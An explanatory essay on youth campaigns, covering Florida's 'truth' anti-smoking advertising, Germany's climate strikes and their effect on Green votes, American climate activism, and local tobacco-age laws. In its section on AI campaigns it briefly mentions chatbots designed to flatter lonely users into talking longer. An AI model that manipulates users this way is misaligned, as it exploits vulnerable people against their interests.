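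The young people's veto over the advertisements may have mattered more than writing them would have. Adults usually approve advertising meant for teenagers, but they are poor judges of it. In an early survey of Florida adults who knew the campaign, 73% liked its intent and tone, but fewer than a third expected it to reduce teenage smoking. The programme's press secretary, Damien Filer, recalled legislators complaining that the advertisements did not appeal to them, and said the advertisements weren't supposed to. An adult committee could easily have toned them down.

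### What happened to smoking in Florida

Young people's attitudes changed quickly. Florida State University surveyed them by telephone before the launch and again five months into the programme. By the second survey, about 90% could confirm that they had seen the advertising, and more of them than before thought the tobacco industry was deceptive and aimed its marketing at the young.

Florida also surveyed students in their schools. Between 1998 and 2002, the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past 30 days fell from 27.4% to 17.8%, and the share of middle-school students fell from 18.5% to 9.2%. Kennedy and colleagues credit the programme with both declines.

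These figures compare smoking before and after the programme, but youth smoking was falling across the United States at the time. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates programme evaluations, smoking fell by 36% nationally between 1997 and 2002 among students in grades 8, 10 and 12 combined, compared with 35% among Florida's high-school students. Among eighth-graders nationally, it fell by 45%, close to the halving in Florida's middle schools. The comparison is rough, because the surveys differ and Florida's figures cover four years rather than five. The national figures also include Florida and, from 2000, the effect of the national "truth" campaign. Even so, most of Florida's decline could have happened without its programme.

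The better evidence compares Florida with other places. *Confirming 'truth'* (Niederdeppe, Farrelly and Haviland, 2004) found that smoking was substantially less common among Florida's teenagers than among teenagers elsewhere in late 2001 and early 2002, whereas earlier studies had found similar rates before the campaign began. Florida's teenagers were also more likely to hold the beliefs that the campaign promoted, and the only beliefs associated with whether a teenager smoked were two of these. This is what one would expect if the advertising worked by changing what teenagers believed.

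Cigarette companies had raised prices nationwide by 50 cents a pack, which probably reduced smoking everywhere but can't explain why Florida did better than other states. However, comparing Florida with other states does not separate the effect of the advertising from that of the rest of its programme. The state had also doubled its patrols of shops that might sell to minors, police could give underage smokers a $25 ticket, and schools had new lessons, including mathematics problems about tobacco executives' profits.

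### The national campaign

The American Legacy Foundation, created under a later settlement between the companies and 46 states, launched the national version in February 2000. The strongest study of it is *Evidence of a dose-response relationship* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005). The researchers used an existing survey of about 50,000 students a year in grades 8, 10 and 12, from 1997 to 2002, and relied on the fact that some parts of the country had received much more of the advertising than others.

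The researchers measured exposure in gross rating points, an advertising industry unit equal to the percentage of the audience that an advertisement reaches multiplied by the number of times it reaches them. An advertisement that reaches half of all teenagers twice scores 100. For each of 210 television markets, the researchers added up the points since the campaign's launch and tested whether students in high-exposure markets were less likely to smoke. They adjusted for students' sex, ethnicity and parents' education, for local income, and for each state's cigarette prices and spending on tobacco control.

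Smoking fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, so they attributed about 22% of the decline to "truth", or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. By their estimate, the remaining 78% had other causes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that welcomed the study, lists several: higher prices, smoke-free workplaces and public places, limits on marketing, and state programmes.

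The design is much better than a before-and-after survey, but nobody assigned the advertising at random. If markets with heavy exposure also had more active schools or stricter local laws, the estimated effect of "truth" would include some of theirs. CrimeSolutions rates the campaign "promising" and advises caution for this reason.

The 22% also doesn't isolate the effect of industry denormalisation. The settlement with the 46 states restricted attacks on the industry, a provision that one Florida official called "the Florida clause". The national advertisements still attacked the companies. In the best known, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths. But the campaign also covered addiction, disease and the ingredients of cigarettes.

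Farrelly and other researchers later analysed data up to 2004 from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, whose interviewers questioned 8,904 people aged 12 to 17 in 1997 and again every year after that. An extra 10,000 rating points, equivalent to every teenager in a market seeing the advertisements 100 times, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke.

In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) asked young people which campaigns they remembered. Those who recalled "truth" had stronger anti-smoking beliefs and were less likely to start smoking. Those who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke", which a tobacco company paid for, were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but not more likely to start. Recall is a weaker measure of exposure than rating points, because teenagers who already dislike smoking may pay more attention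 to anti-smoking advertisements. One of the four researchers also worked for the foundation that ran "truth".

Not every study found an effect. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking Disparities among Young Adults* used data from 2002 to 2017 and found no link between exposure to the campaigns in the last year of school and starting to smoke by about age 20. The protection may wear off, or television ratings may have become a poor measure of what teenagers were watching, as many had moved to social media.

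There is little direct evidence that the campaign changed the norm. Newswise's *Youth smoking prevention campaign increases accuracy of teens peer smoking perceptions* reports that teenagers' average estimate of how many of their peers smoked fell from 45% around the start of 2000 to 38% in late 2003. They still overestimated by a wide margin. Their estimates fell by about as much as smoking did, so they may simply have noticed fewer smokers around them.

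### After Florida's advertisements stopped

If advertising had reduced smoking, smoking might rise once the advertising ended. Florida became a test of this when its legislature cut the programme's funding. In *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) compared six telephone surveys from the campaign years with two from 2004 and 2006, after the campaign. Each survey covered about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17.

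| Smoked in the past 30 days | September 1998 | May 2001 (end of campaign) | May 2004 | December 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 and over | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Aged 15 and under | 7.0% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 6.1% |

The 21% rise in smoking among the older group between 2004 and 2006 is weak evidence that smoking rebounded in Florida, though it is often what people mean by the rebound. The 2006 rate was still below the rate in the campaign's last year. Dietz and colleagues got a p-value of 0.05 using a one-tailed test, which tests only for a rise. The more usual two-tailed test on the same numbers gives about 0.11, which most researchers would not call significant. The changes among younger teenagers after 2001 were not significant either.

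The survey results also fluctuate. In the full series from Dietz and colleagues, smoking among those aged 15 and under rose from 7.0% to 10.5% in the middle of the campaign, then fell to 5.7% a year later. Because the rate varied this much while the advertisements were on television, a two-point rise after they stopped is weak evidence that stopping them had an effect.

The delay needs explaining too, because smoking among older teenagers kept falling for three years after the campaign ended. Dietz and colleagues suggest that teenagers who had seen the advertisements at 13 were still affected by them at 16, and that smoking rose only once this group had grown up. That is plausible, but two other things may also have kept smoking down. The wider programme still had $37 million in its 2003 budget, and Florida's voters had banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants in 2002. Without a comparison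 state, the surveys cannot show which of these mattered.

Florida's later experience suggests that money alone was not enough. From 2007, the state had a new tobacco programme with a guaranteed budget of about $60 million a year, but it focused on helping smokers quit and ran a media campaign that Kennedy and colleagues call ineffective. They found no measurable effect on youth smoking by 2010.

### Whether teenage control made the difference

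Michael Eriksen, who directed the CDC's smoking office, said in 1999 that the solution to teenage smoking "has to come from kids themselves". None of the evaluations tested this, because they either measured how much advertising teenagers had seen or compared a state that had the whole programme with places that did not. Florida introduced the teenage board, the attack on the industry and the big budget all at once, so its results cannot show what the board contributed.

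Some evidence suggests that the message mattered more than who controlled it. Bracken cites evaluators in California who concluded that the state's advertising became less effective when it turned from the tobacco industry's practices to health risks. The best comparison for youth control is probably The Real Cost, a national campaign run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed 5,185 young people from 2013 to 2016 and found that the campaign was also associated with fewer of them starting to smoke. A government agency can apparently produce advertising that works on teenagers, though it may still need to listen to them first.

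Researchers in Oregon randomly assigned 40 middle schools to receive either no campaign or a combination of anti-smoking marketing for students and activities that encouraged parents to discuss tobacco. The combination appeared to prevent some smoking. But adults designed it, and no group of schools received the same campaign under students' control. To isolate the effect of youth control, a state would have to give two sets of counties the same money and the same agency, and let teenagers veto the advertisements in only one set.

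### Youth smoking and vaping now

Teenage cigarette smoking has almost disappeared in the United States. Nearly 30% of high-school students smoked around the turn of the century, according to the Daily Sabah's report on the 2024 survey. By 2025, the figure was 1.8% (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026). Farrelly and colleagues' estimate that "truth" accounted for 22% of the decline applies only to the years up to 2002, not to the whole period.

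Vaping took a different course. In 2019, 20% of middle- and high-school students used e-cigarettes, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth to a record low*, and this pushed total tobacco use up to 23%. The latest complete figures come from the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* for 2025:

| Used in the past 30 days | Middle- and high-school students, 2025 |
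|---|---|
| Any tobacco product | 7.2% |
| E-cigarettes | 5.2% |
| Nicotine pouches | 1.7% |
| Cigarettes | 1.4% |

The decline may be levelling off. A separate national survey in 2025 found no statistically significant recent fall in youth tobacco use, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *2025 Monitoring the Future Survey Shows Youth Tobacco Use Remains a Serious Problem* (2025).

The vaping boom shows that a norm against one product may not extend to a similar one. By 2019, American teenagers had grown up with almost two decades of "truth" advertising and very few of them smoked, but one in five had taken up vaping. They had apparently learned that only gullible people smoked cigarettes and had not applied that lesson to a device that looked and smelled different.

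### Attacking the conduct of AI companies

An AI campaign on this model would target the companies rather than users. It could publicise a developer that released a model after its own tests had found a serious danger, or one that lobbied in private against rules it had praised in public. It might aim to establish the norm that no respectable company releases a powerful model before outsiders have tested it. Some of Florida's methods would cost very little. For example, students could ring an AI company, ask who checks its models and what happens when a model fails, and post a recording of the call where the law allows it.

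About three-quarters of American students did not smoke in 1999, so "truth" was mostly asking its audience to continue not smoking. An AI campaign can't do the same, because many of the teenagers it addresses already use AI. It needs a narrower target, such as chatbots designed to flatter lonely users into talking for longer. "Truth" relied on teenagers' resentment of manipulation, and someone who finds a chatbot useful can still resent being manipulated by it.

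Persuading people to give up chatbots would also achieve much less than persuading them not to smoke. Every teenager who doesn't smoke is a gain for public health, even if no law changes. A teenager who gives up chatbots may benefit personally, but does almost nothing to reduce the risk from a dangerous model that a company is training for other customers. A change in attitudes reduces the larger risks only if it affects laws, investors, or the engineers companies want to hire.

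"Truth" could also quote the industry's own past statements about its marketing and the health effects of smoking. Even so, one Florida legislator, Kenneth Pruitt, complained that the advertisements mocked people who "have not broken any laws". AI campaigners work on harms that are more disputed, and they need evidence for each accusation. A false accusation would give the company an easy way to dismiss the others.

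The amount of advertising is probably the hardest thing to copy. Farrelly and colleagues found little effect in the first months of the national campaign, and the later estimate of a 20% lower risk was for about 100 viewings per teenager. A student group with one popular video gets far fewer viewings per teenager, so it has no reason to expect a change in behaviour based on the "truth" studies. But it could test whether it is changing opinions. It could find 20 willing schools, randomly pick ten to get the campaign this term, and ask students in all 20 the same questions about AI companies before the other ten get it.

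## Using mass protest: the climate strikes

Florida spent more than $20 million on anti-smoking advertising in its campaign's first year, while a march can put a message on the evening news for very little money. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began sitting outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Pupils in other countries copied her, mostly on Fridays, and their movement became known as Fridays for Future. It grew fastest in Germany, where school and university students ran it and up to 1.4 million people marched at its peak in 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*.

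Germany also has the best evidence on what the strikes achieved, because more than nine in ten of its counties had at least one protest in 2019 and the country held several elections in the next two years.

### Counting marchers and votes

Because nobody kept a full record of how many people marched or where they had come from, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) estimated both from mobile phone data in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*. They first listed the dates and places of 3,906 climate protests in 2019, using information from local authorities, social media and the movement's website. They then used a phone network's data to find the number of journeys each day within and between German counties, which covered about 260,000 pairs of places. They estimated the normal traffic for each pair from days without protests. When a county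 had a protest, they counted any journeys to it above the normal number as marchers from the counties where those journeys began.

Some of those extra travellers must have been going shopping rather than to a strike, but the estimates were close to official head counts where these existed. The same method could also predict how many away fans would travel to a football match.

The researchers then measured how much the Green Party's vote share in each county had changed since the previous election of the same kind, using the 2019 European election, the 2021 federal election and the state elections in between. Where protest participation was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between a county and the average), the Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points. They had averaged 15.4%, so this is about 5% more votes. The accepted manuscript gives this increase as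 0.5%, which looks like an arithmetic error. The extra 0.76 points is about an eighth of the Greens' average gain of 5.9 points. Turnout hardly changed, which suggests that the Greens took votes from other parties rather than bringing out people who would have stayed at home.

Fabel and colleagues tested whether places where support for green politics was already growing had produced both more marchers and more Green voters. They adjusted for changes in population, age, income and unemployment, and checked earlier elections. Before the strikes, the counties with many marchers in 2019 had not been moving towards the Greens any faster than others. This was true even after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when environmental worries rose across Germany. If these counties simply reacted more strongly whenever the environment was in the news, their Green vote should have risen faster then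 too.

### What the rain adds

The researchers also used the weather to get better evidence of cause and effect. Rain on the morning of a march keeps some people at home, and which county gets rain on a given day is close to chance. Suppose two counties usually have similar weather in March, but one was wet on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. If the wet county had fewer marchers and then moved less towards the Greens, the missing marchers are a likely reason. An earlier study used the same method for the Tea Party, the American conservative movement. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) recounts that places with good weather on the day of the Tea Party's 2009 protests cast more Republican votes in 2010, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress.

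In Germany, the result depends on the statistical model. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar weather and politics, so Fabel and colleagues preferred a model that allows for this. In that model, the Greens gained 0.43 points per standard deviation of participation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.85, which only just excludes zero. The standard model's estimate is much larger, at 2.3 points, but too uncertain to be statistically significant. The direct link between rain and the Green vote is also uncertain. It is described as significant in the paper's text, but the p-value in the accompanying table is 0.092, above the usual limit of 0.05.

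Rain on a single day makes a weak natural experiment, because one band of rain covers dozens of counties at once. The rainfall results are consistent with the strikes having won votes for the Greens, but most of the evidence comes from the ordinary comparison between counties and the lack of any earlier trend.

### Parents, politicians and newspapers

Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so someone else had to change their vote. Fabel and colleagues tested three explanations.

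A daily poll asked a total of 76,563 people how they had voted last time and how they would vote now. Where strike participation was one standard deviation higher, people living with children were 0.46 points more likely to say they would switch to the Greens. People living without children showed no such difference. The whole effect came from respondents aged 31 to 55, who are the most likely to have school-age children, though the poll did not ask how old the children were.

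When protest in their constituency was one standard deviation higher, Green politicians also posted more about climate on Twitter, with the share of their posts on the subject rising by about 18%. Members of the far-right AfD posted more about it too, mostly to attack the strikers. After a comparable rise in protest, local newspapers printed about 9% more articles mentioning climate change, though some of those articles just reported on the march.

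These explanations don't fit together as well as the researchers suggest. People without children read the same local papers and could see the same posts, yet their voting intentions did not change. This makes the parents look much more important than the politicians or the press. The poll and the election results also point to different sources for the new Green voters. Parents in the poll were leaving the two big parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, while the parties that lost significantly in the election results were three smaller ones, including the AfD.

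An experiment in North Carolina supports the idea that children can change their parents' minds. Lawson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 15 teachers either to teach a course on climate change or to carry on as usual. The pupils were aged 10 to 14. Those who took the course did four classroom activities and a local field project, and interviewed a parent about how the weather had changed. The researchers surveyed 238 families before and after, using a 16-point scale of concern. Concern rose by 2.05 points more among children who took the course than among the other children, and by 4.29 points more among their parents than among the other parents. Fathers and conservatives, who had been the least worried, changed most, and daughters influenced their parents more than sons did.

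Parents' worry rose twice as much as that of the children who were supposedly persuading them, which is odd. Lawson attributes the whole effect on parents to the change in their children, but in the study's own figures the course still had a separate effect on parents after allowing for that change. Perhaps parents thought more about the subject simply because their children interviewed them about the weather. With only 15 teachers, a few enthusiastic ones could also have made a large difference. The experiment measured only worry, which does not necessarily change how people vote.

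*Novel approach to delivering pro-environmental messages significantly shifts norms and motivation* found that children were no more effective than adults as spokespeople for the environment. The children's influence in North Carolina may have come from their family relationships rather than their youth, so campaigners should not expect a 12-year-old speaking on a stage to have the same effect as one talking to family at home.

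### How well the German result holds up elsewhere

Several other studies of Germany had similar results. Valentim, in *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, used a different record of the protests and also found that they raised the Green vote, more so where voters saw them repeatedly. Other environmentally friendly behaviour did not change. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, compared people who happened to answer a long-running survey in the two weeks before a major climate protest with those who answered in the two weeks after. The share concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests. The increase was small, but 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015, so there were few people left to persuade. The effect was larger when fewer people were concerned to begin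 with.

Members of parliament also paid more attention to climate after the school strikes began. Raisch and Zohlnhöfer (2020), in *Beeinflussen Klima-Schulstreiks die politische Agenda?*, found this increase in all seven parties after reading 78,000 tweets by 89 members. That is only a before-and-after comparison. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites better evidence, from research comparing members whose districts had more or fewer protests. Those with more protests posted more on Facebook and took a greater part in parliamentary debates on climate policy. The Climate Emergency Fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in such findings, but this one is reasonably sound. The additional Facebook posts were about the strikers, while the additional attention to policy appeared only in parliament. A single protest in a district made no difference,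 but several protests did.

Results outside Germany are less encouraging. *From Streets to Ballots* (Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha, 2024) applied the rainfall method to the 2019 European election across the continent. In regions that had a strike, Green parties did better where the day was drier, but the radical right gained even more. The strikes may therefore have provoked a backlash, although in Germany the AfD lost votes where more people had marched. The finding is also uncertain because the signs reverse in a second version of the calculation that ranks regions by rainfall. The two versions may not actually conflict. For example, the signs would reverse if the ranking ran from wettest to driest.

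American protests have had much weaker effects. Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, including the 2019 climate strike, in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*. Online interest in the protesters' issue jumped at the start of most waves but returned to normal within two weeks. Only the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 clearly shifted opinion and voting, though the results varied with the method. Size alone does not explain the exception, since three of the other waves were larger. The revised paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds that the other protests also had minimal effects on legislation.

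Part of the contrast with Germany may come from the electoral system. German parents worried about climate could switch to a party that specialised in it, knowing that 15% of the vote would win about 15% of the seats. In the United States, parents had two parties to choose from, and usually had a long-standing preference for one of them.

However, all the comparisons between places miss any change in opinion that the strikes caused across the whole country. Thunberg was on television everywhere, including in counties where nobody marched. The share of Germans who named the environment among the country's most pressing problems rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019, and no county study can establish how much of that rise was due to the strikes.

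Later climate groups tried more disruptive tactics. Last Generation, founded in 2021, blocked roads and sprayed buildings with orange paint. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) found no significant effect of its protests on support for the Greens or worry about the climate. But the study could match only 29 protests with survey interviews, and its estimate for Green support is compatible with anything from a five-point loss to a seven-point gain, so the protests may still have reduced support.

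Some activists hope that a radical group will make a moderate one look reasonable. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened briefly, with no lasting gain for the strikers. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, news articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future, and so were readers' comments in left-leaning outlets. Comments in right-leaning outlets became more hostile.

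### From votes to law in Germany

The strikers chose demands that a government could grant. In April 2019 they published a list of these demands with dates and numbers, which makes it easy to check which ones were met.

| Demand, April 2019 | German law by the summer of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Net-zero emissions by 2035 | Net zero by 2045 |
| No coal power after 2030 | No coal power after 2038 at the latest |
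| A carbon price of €180 a tonne | €25 a tonne from January 2021 |

Chancellor Angela Merkel's government agreed its climate package on 20 September 2019, the day of the largest strike. It was Germany's first national climate law with binding targets for each part of the economy. The timing suggests that the strikes made the government act sooner, but Germany was also about to miss its European targets, and a commission had recommended the date for ending coal power before most Germans had heard of Fridays for Future.

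Germany's carbon price shows how votes can influence legislation. The government first proposed €10 a tonne, but it needed the consent of the upper house, which represents the state governments. The Greens were in many of those governments and got the price raised to €25. The government moved the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045 only after young plaintiffs and others won a case in the constitutional court in 2021.

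Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reports the county study's estimate that the strikes produced about 7% of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021. The party gained about six points in the 2021 federal election, so the strikes' share would be about 0.4 points, or some three of its 118 seats. The estimate leaves out any nationwide effect, but it gives reason to doubt that schoolchildren put the Greens into government.

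In government, the Greens disappointed many who had marched. In 2022 they accepted the demolition of the village of Lützerath for a coal mine in exchange for ending coal power in western Germany by 2030. Green leaders considered this a good bargain, but activists occupied the village and had to be dragged out. In 2023 a law on replacing gas and oil heating caused a furious row because voters could see what it might cost them.

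The movement was shrinking by then. The pandemic had stopped large gatherings in 2020, and its leaders began meeting politicians instead. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made energy prices the main worry. The research group More in Common found in a survey that support for the climate movement had halved in two years. It attributed the fall to the road blockades, though Fridays for Future had publicly rejected them. Green European Journal's *What Happened to Germany's Climate Movement?* points to a simpler problem as well, that the pupils who had walked out of class were now adults.

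About 20,000 people joined the Berlin strike before the 2021 election. Before the February 2025 election, early police estimates put the crowd at 2,000 to 3,000, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*. Most Germans still considered climate change a threat, but parties no longer wanted to campaign on it.

Yet the Greens won one of their largest concessions a month after losing that election. The incoming chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to change the constitution to borrow for defence and infrastructure. He needed two-thirds of the outgoing parliament, in which the Greens still held the seats they had won in 2021. They made him set aside €100 billion for climate spending and put the goal of climate neutrality by 2045 into the constitution's text on the new fund. The strikers' three or so seats did not decide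 the vote, which passed with more than 20 to spare. But the Greens could bargain with Merz because they held seats, which last for years after a protest ends.

### The Sunrise Movement and American climate law

American activists, mostly in their early and mid twenties, founded the Sunrise Movement in 2017 and concentrated on the Democratic Party. A week after the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2018, Sunrise members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker. They wanted a committee to draft a Green New Deal, a huge programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. Police arrested 51 protesters. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected at 29, came to support them, and her visit made the protest national news.

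Nancy Pelosi gave the Sunrise Movement a climate committee with no power to write bills. The Senate voted down the Green New Deal resolution 57 to 0 in March 2019, with almost every Democrat voting "present" to avoid taking a position. Sunrise had more success with candidates. It campaigned for Senator Ed Markey, who beat Joe Kennedy III in a 2020 primary, and its director, Varshini Prakash, joined the group that negotiated Joe Biden's climate platform after he won the nomination.

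The Inflation Reduction Act followed in August 2022, with an estimated $369 billion for energy and climate. It was the largest climate law in American history, but it passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote, so Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, could decide what it contained. He removed a scheme that would have penalised electricity companies for slow progress, and added guarantees for oil and gas leasing. The final text did not include the Civilian Climate Corps, a jobs programme that Sunrise had particularly wanted.

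Sunrise can reasonably claim to have made climate a priority for Democratic candidates, but its claim to have shaped the contents of the law is weak. A protest that comes just before a success may have contributed little to it, as the timing of the final deal shows. On 25 July 2022 police arrested six congressional staff members who were sitting in at the office of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, to demand that he reopen talks with Manchin. Schumer and Manchin announced their agreement two days later, but they had secretly resumed talks a week before the sit-in.

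In July 2025 President Trump signed a budget act that repealed much of the law. It ended the tax credit for electric cars that September. Wind and solar farms could still get tax credits only if they started construction by July 2026 or were operating by the end of 2027. The act kept some of the credits for nuclear power and batteries. Biden had also set up a smaller climate corps by executive action in 2023, but his officials wound it down before Trump took office. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for most federal climate rules.

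Supporters of the 2022 law had expected its subsidies to protect it from repeal, since much of the money went to districts with Republican representatives. Some of those representatives asked their leaders to keep the credits, but most of them later voted for the repeal. Sunrise had built its influence within the Democratic Party, so it had very little left once Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

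### Denmark and Nepal

Denmark is an example of what a march can achieve when campaigners have already made a specific proposal. A citizens' initiative there can go before parliament if it collects 50,000 signatures. In early 2019, environmental organisations and the Green Student Movement used this procedure to propose a binding climate law, and quickly collected more signatures than they needed. School strikes and a large march in Copenhagen that May kept the subject in the news until the general election in June, which Danes called the climate election.

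Parliament had not acted on the initiative when the election was called. But the Social Democrats, who had campaigned on cutting emissions by 60% by 2030, needed the support of smaller parties to form a government, so they agreed to 70%. The Climate Act of 2020 made that target law. It also requires the government to present a climate programme every year and lets parliament hold the minister to account for it. Most parties voted for the law, including right-wing ones, and a new coalition kept it in 2022.

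The students were one group among many, and Danish voters were already concerned about climate. But unlike the American strikers, the students had a text that politicians could adopt, an election within months, and several parties competing for the same voters. Broad support also made the law safer than the American one, which no Republican voted for.

Nepal's protests were faster and far more violent. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children on expensive holidays. On 8 September crowds of them marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and police shot at them. At least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned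 the next day while rioters burned the parliament building. The death toll eventually passed 70.

Like the British exam grades of 2020, the ban was easy to reverse, because one government could do it in an evening. But the ban was the trigger and not the main grievance, so lifting it did not end the protests. Protesters debated on the chat platform Discord who should lead an interim government, and Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice, took the post. Elections in March 2026 brought a new party to power under Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old former rapper who had been mayor of Kathmandu.

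This is the most successful youth protest described here, judged by who holds office, but it would be a terrible model to copy. The protesters neither planned nor foresaw the killings, and nobody could have known on 8 September whether the result would be an election or a military government. A change of government also doesn't settle what the rules for social media should be.

### Marching about AI

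Protests about the dangers of AI have been tiny compared with the climate strikes. PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models until they can be made safe. About 60 people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, over a model that Google had released without a full safety report. In February 2026 a couple of hundred people marched past the London offices of several AI companies, and organisers called it the largest march of its kind so far. In March a similar number went to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on another march.

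None of these protests can be shown to have changed a law or a company's decision. The June 2025 protest did lead to some political support. Protesters made the narrow complaint that Google had broken a public promise, and two months later 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that made the same complaint. In September 2025, three activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those in London asked DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that he would stop releasing new models if every other company stopped too. They got press coverage, but he did not make the statement.

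Adults started these groups and do most of the organising. Students take part, but the best-known youth groups on AI, such as Encode, have focused on legislation. So there is no AI equivalent of the school strike yet, and no evidence on whether one would work.

The largest crowds with a grievance about AI have probably been at planning meetings. Residents in many American towns have opposed data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, because of their noise and their use of power and water. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The residents are mostly adults, and few are worried about losing control of AI, but they ask local councils to refuse permits, which the councils have the power to do.

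A youth movement that copied the climate strikes would have no equivalent of the Green Party for parents to vote for, so it would have to persuade politicians of every party. German members of parliament reacted to several protests in their own districts but ignored single ones, so 30 pupils protesting outside the same representative's office every month may achieve more than one trip to a company's headquarters. The pupils should bring a request that the representative can act on, such as a vote on a particular bill. They should also talk to their parents about it, which is free and has better evidence behind it than any message on a placard.

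## Winning local laws and carrying them upward: tobacco sales

Brookline, Massachusetts, lets residents propose local laws, so students at Brookline High School could propose one without waiting for a representative to sponsor it. In March 2012, a group that met before school to discuss smoking and drinking decided to propose raising the age for buying tobacco from 18 to 19. The petition needed a registered voter to sponsor it, and Eric Dumas, who was 18, volunteered. The town's health director helped him write the text. By the end of May, the Town Meeting, Brookline's legislature, had passed the proposal by 169 votes to 1, according to The Boston Globe's *Teen pushed Brookline bylaw raising tobacco-buying age* (2012).

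Towns suit campaigners who have little money, because the decision-makers are few, live nearby, and may already know the teenager speaking to them. Opponents find towns harder to lobby because there are so many of them. In 2019 the e-cigarette company JUUL could hire lobbyists to cover every state, but Massachusetts alone has 351 cities and towns, many with their own health boards.

A local rule covers few people, though, and buyers can get around it. Another Brookline student, Gabriella Zutrau, predicted that older students would buy cigarettes in neighbouring Allston and pass them on. A local rule is often most useful as a precedent, because the next campaign can copy its text and cite some evidence of what happened after it passed.

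It can be hard to tell who copied whom. Belmont, a nearby town, also raised its tobacco sales age to 19 that May, shortly before Brookline's vote. *Brookline introduces Tobacco-Free Generation law* (Berrick, Bostic and colleagues, 2022) states that Brookline followed Belmont's example. The Boston Globe reported that Belmont's health board had acted after hearing about Dumas. Both accounts can be true, because the Brookline students made their proposal before Belmont acted.

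### The age limit of 21, from Needham to Congress

Adults introduced the minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco. The Board of Health in Needham, another Boston suburb, adopted it in 2003, according to the Needham Observer, and the age rose in yearly steps until it reached 21 in April 2005. No other American town adopted the same limit until 2012. The reasoning was that 15-year-olds often have 18-year-old friends at school who can buy cigarettes for them, but seldom have 21-year-old friends.

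Needham's neighbours kept their minimum sales age at 18, which made a comparison possible. *Community reductions in youth smoking after raising the minimum tobacco sales age* (Kessel Schneider, Buka and colleagues, 2015) used a survey that more than 16,000 high-school students west of Boston answered every two years. Between 2006 and 2010, the share who had smoked in the past 30 days fell from 13% to 7% in Needham, and from 15% to 12% in 16 nearby communities. Drinking fell at a similar rate in both, so Needham's larger drop in smoking was not just part of a general rise in caution. Shop purchases by smokers under 18 also fell much more in Needham, although those smokers could easily have travelled to a town with the lower limit. These results seem to weaken Zutrau's objection.

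The study has serious weaknesses. Its first survey came more than a year after the minimum sales age reached 21, so it lacks a proper baseline. Needham also banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2009. After 2010, smoking fell faster in the other communities. Needham is only one town, so surveying more of its students would not rule out some other local cause.

Campaigners tended to leave out the comparison with neighbouring towns. In slides published by the Clean Air Coalition of BC, Hawaii's campaign said that the policy had "worked in Needham" because youth smoking there fell from 12.9% in 2006 to 5.5% in 2012. But from 2006 to 2010, smoking also fell half as much in neighbouring communities without the policy, so the age limit probably explains at most half of Needham's drop in those years.

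Hawaii was the first state to adopt the limit, which took effect there in January 2016. Hawaii County, which covers the Big Island, had passed it in 2013. Honolulu's council thought only the state could set the limit, and campaigners took the proposal to the state legislature. Jessica Yamauchi's organisation ran the adult-led coalition behind the bill. She told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that it had been "critical" for legislators to hear from high-school and university students, but those students were her own volunteers.

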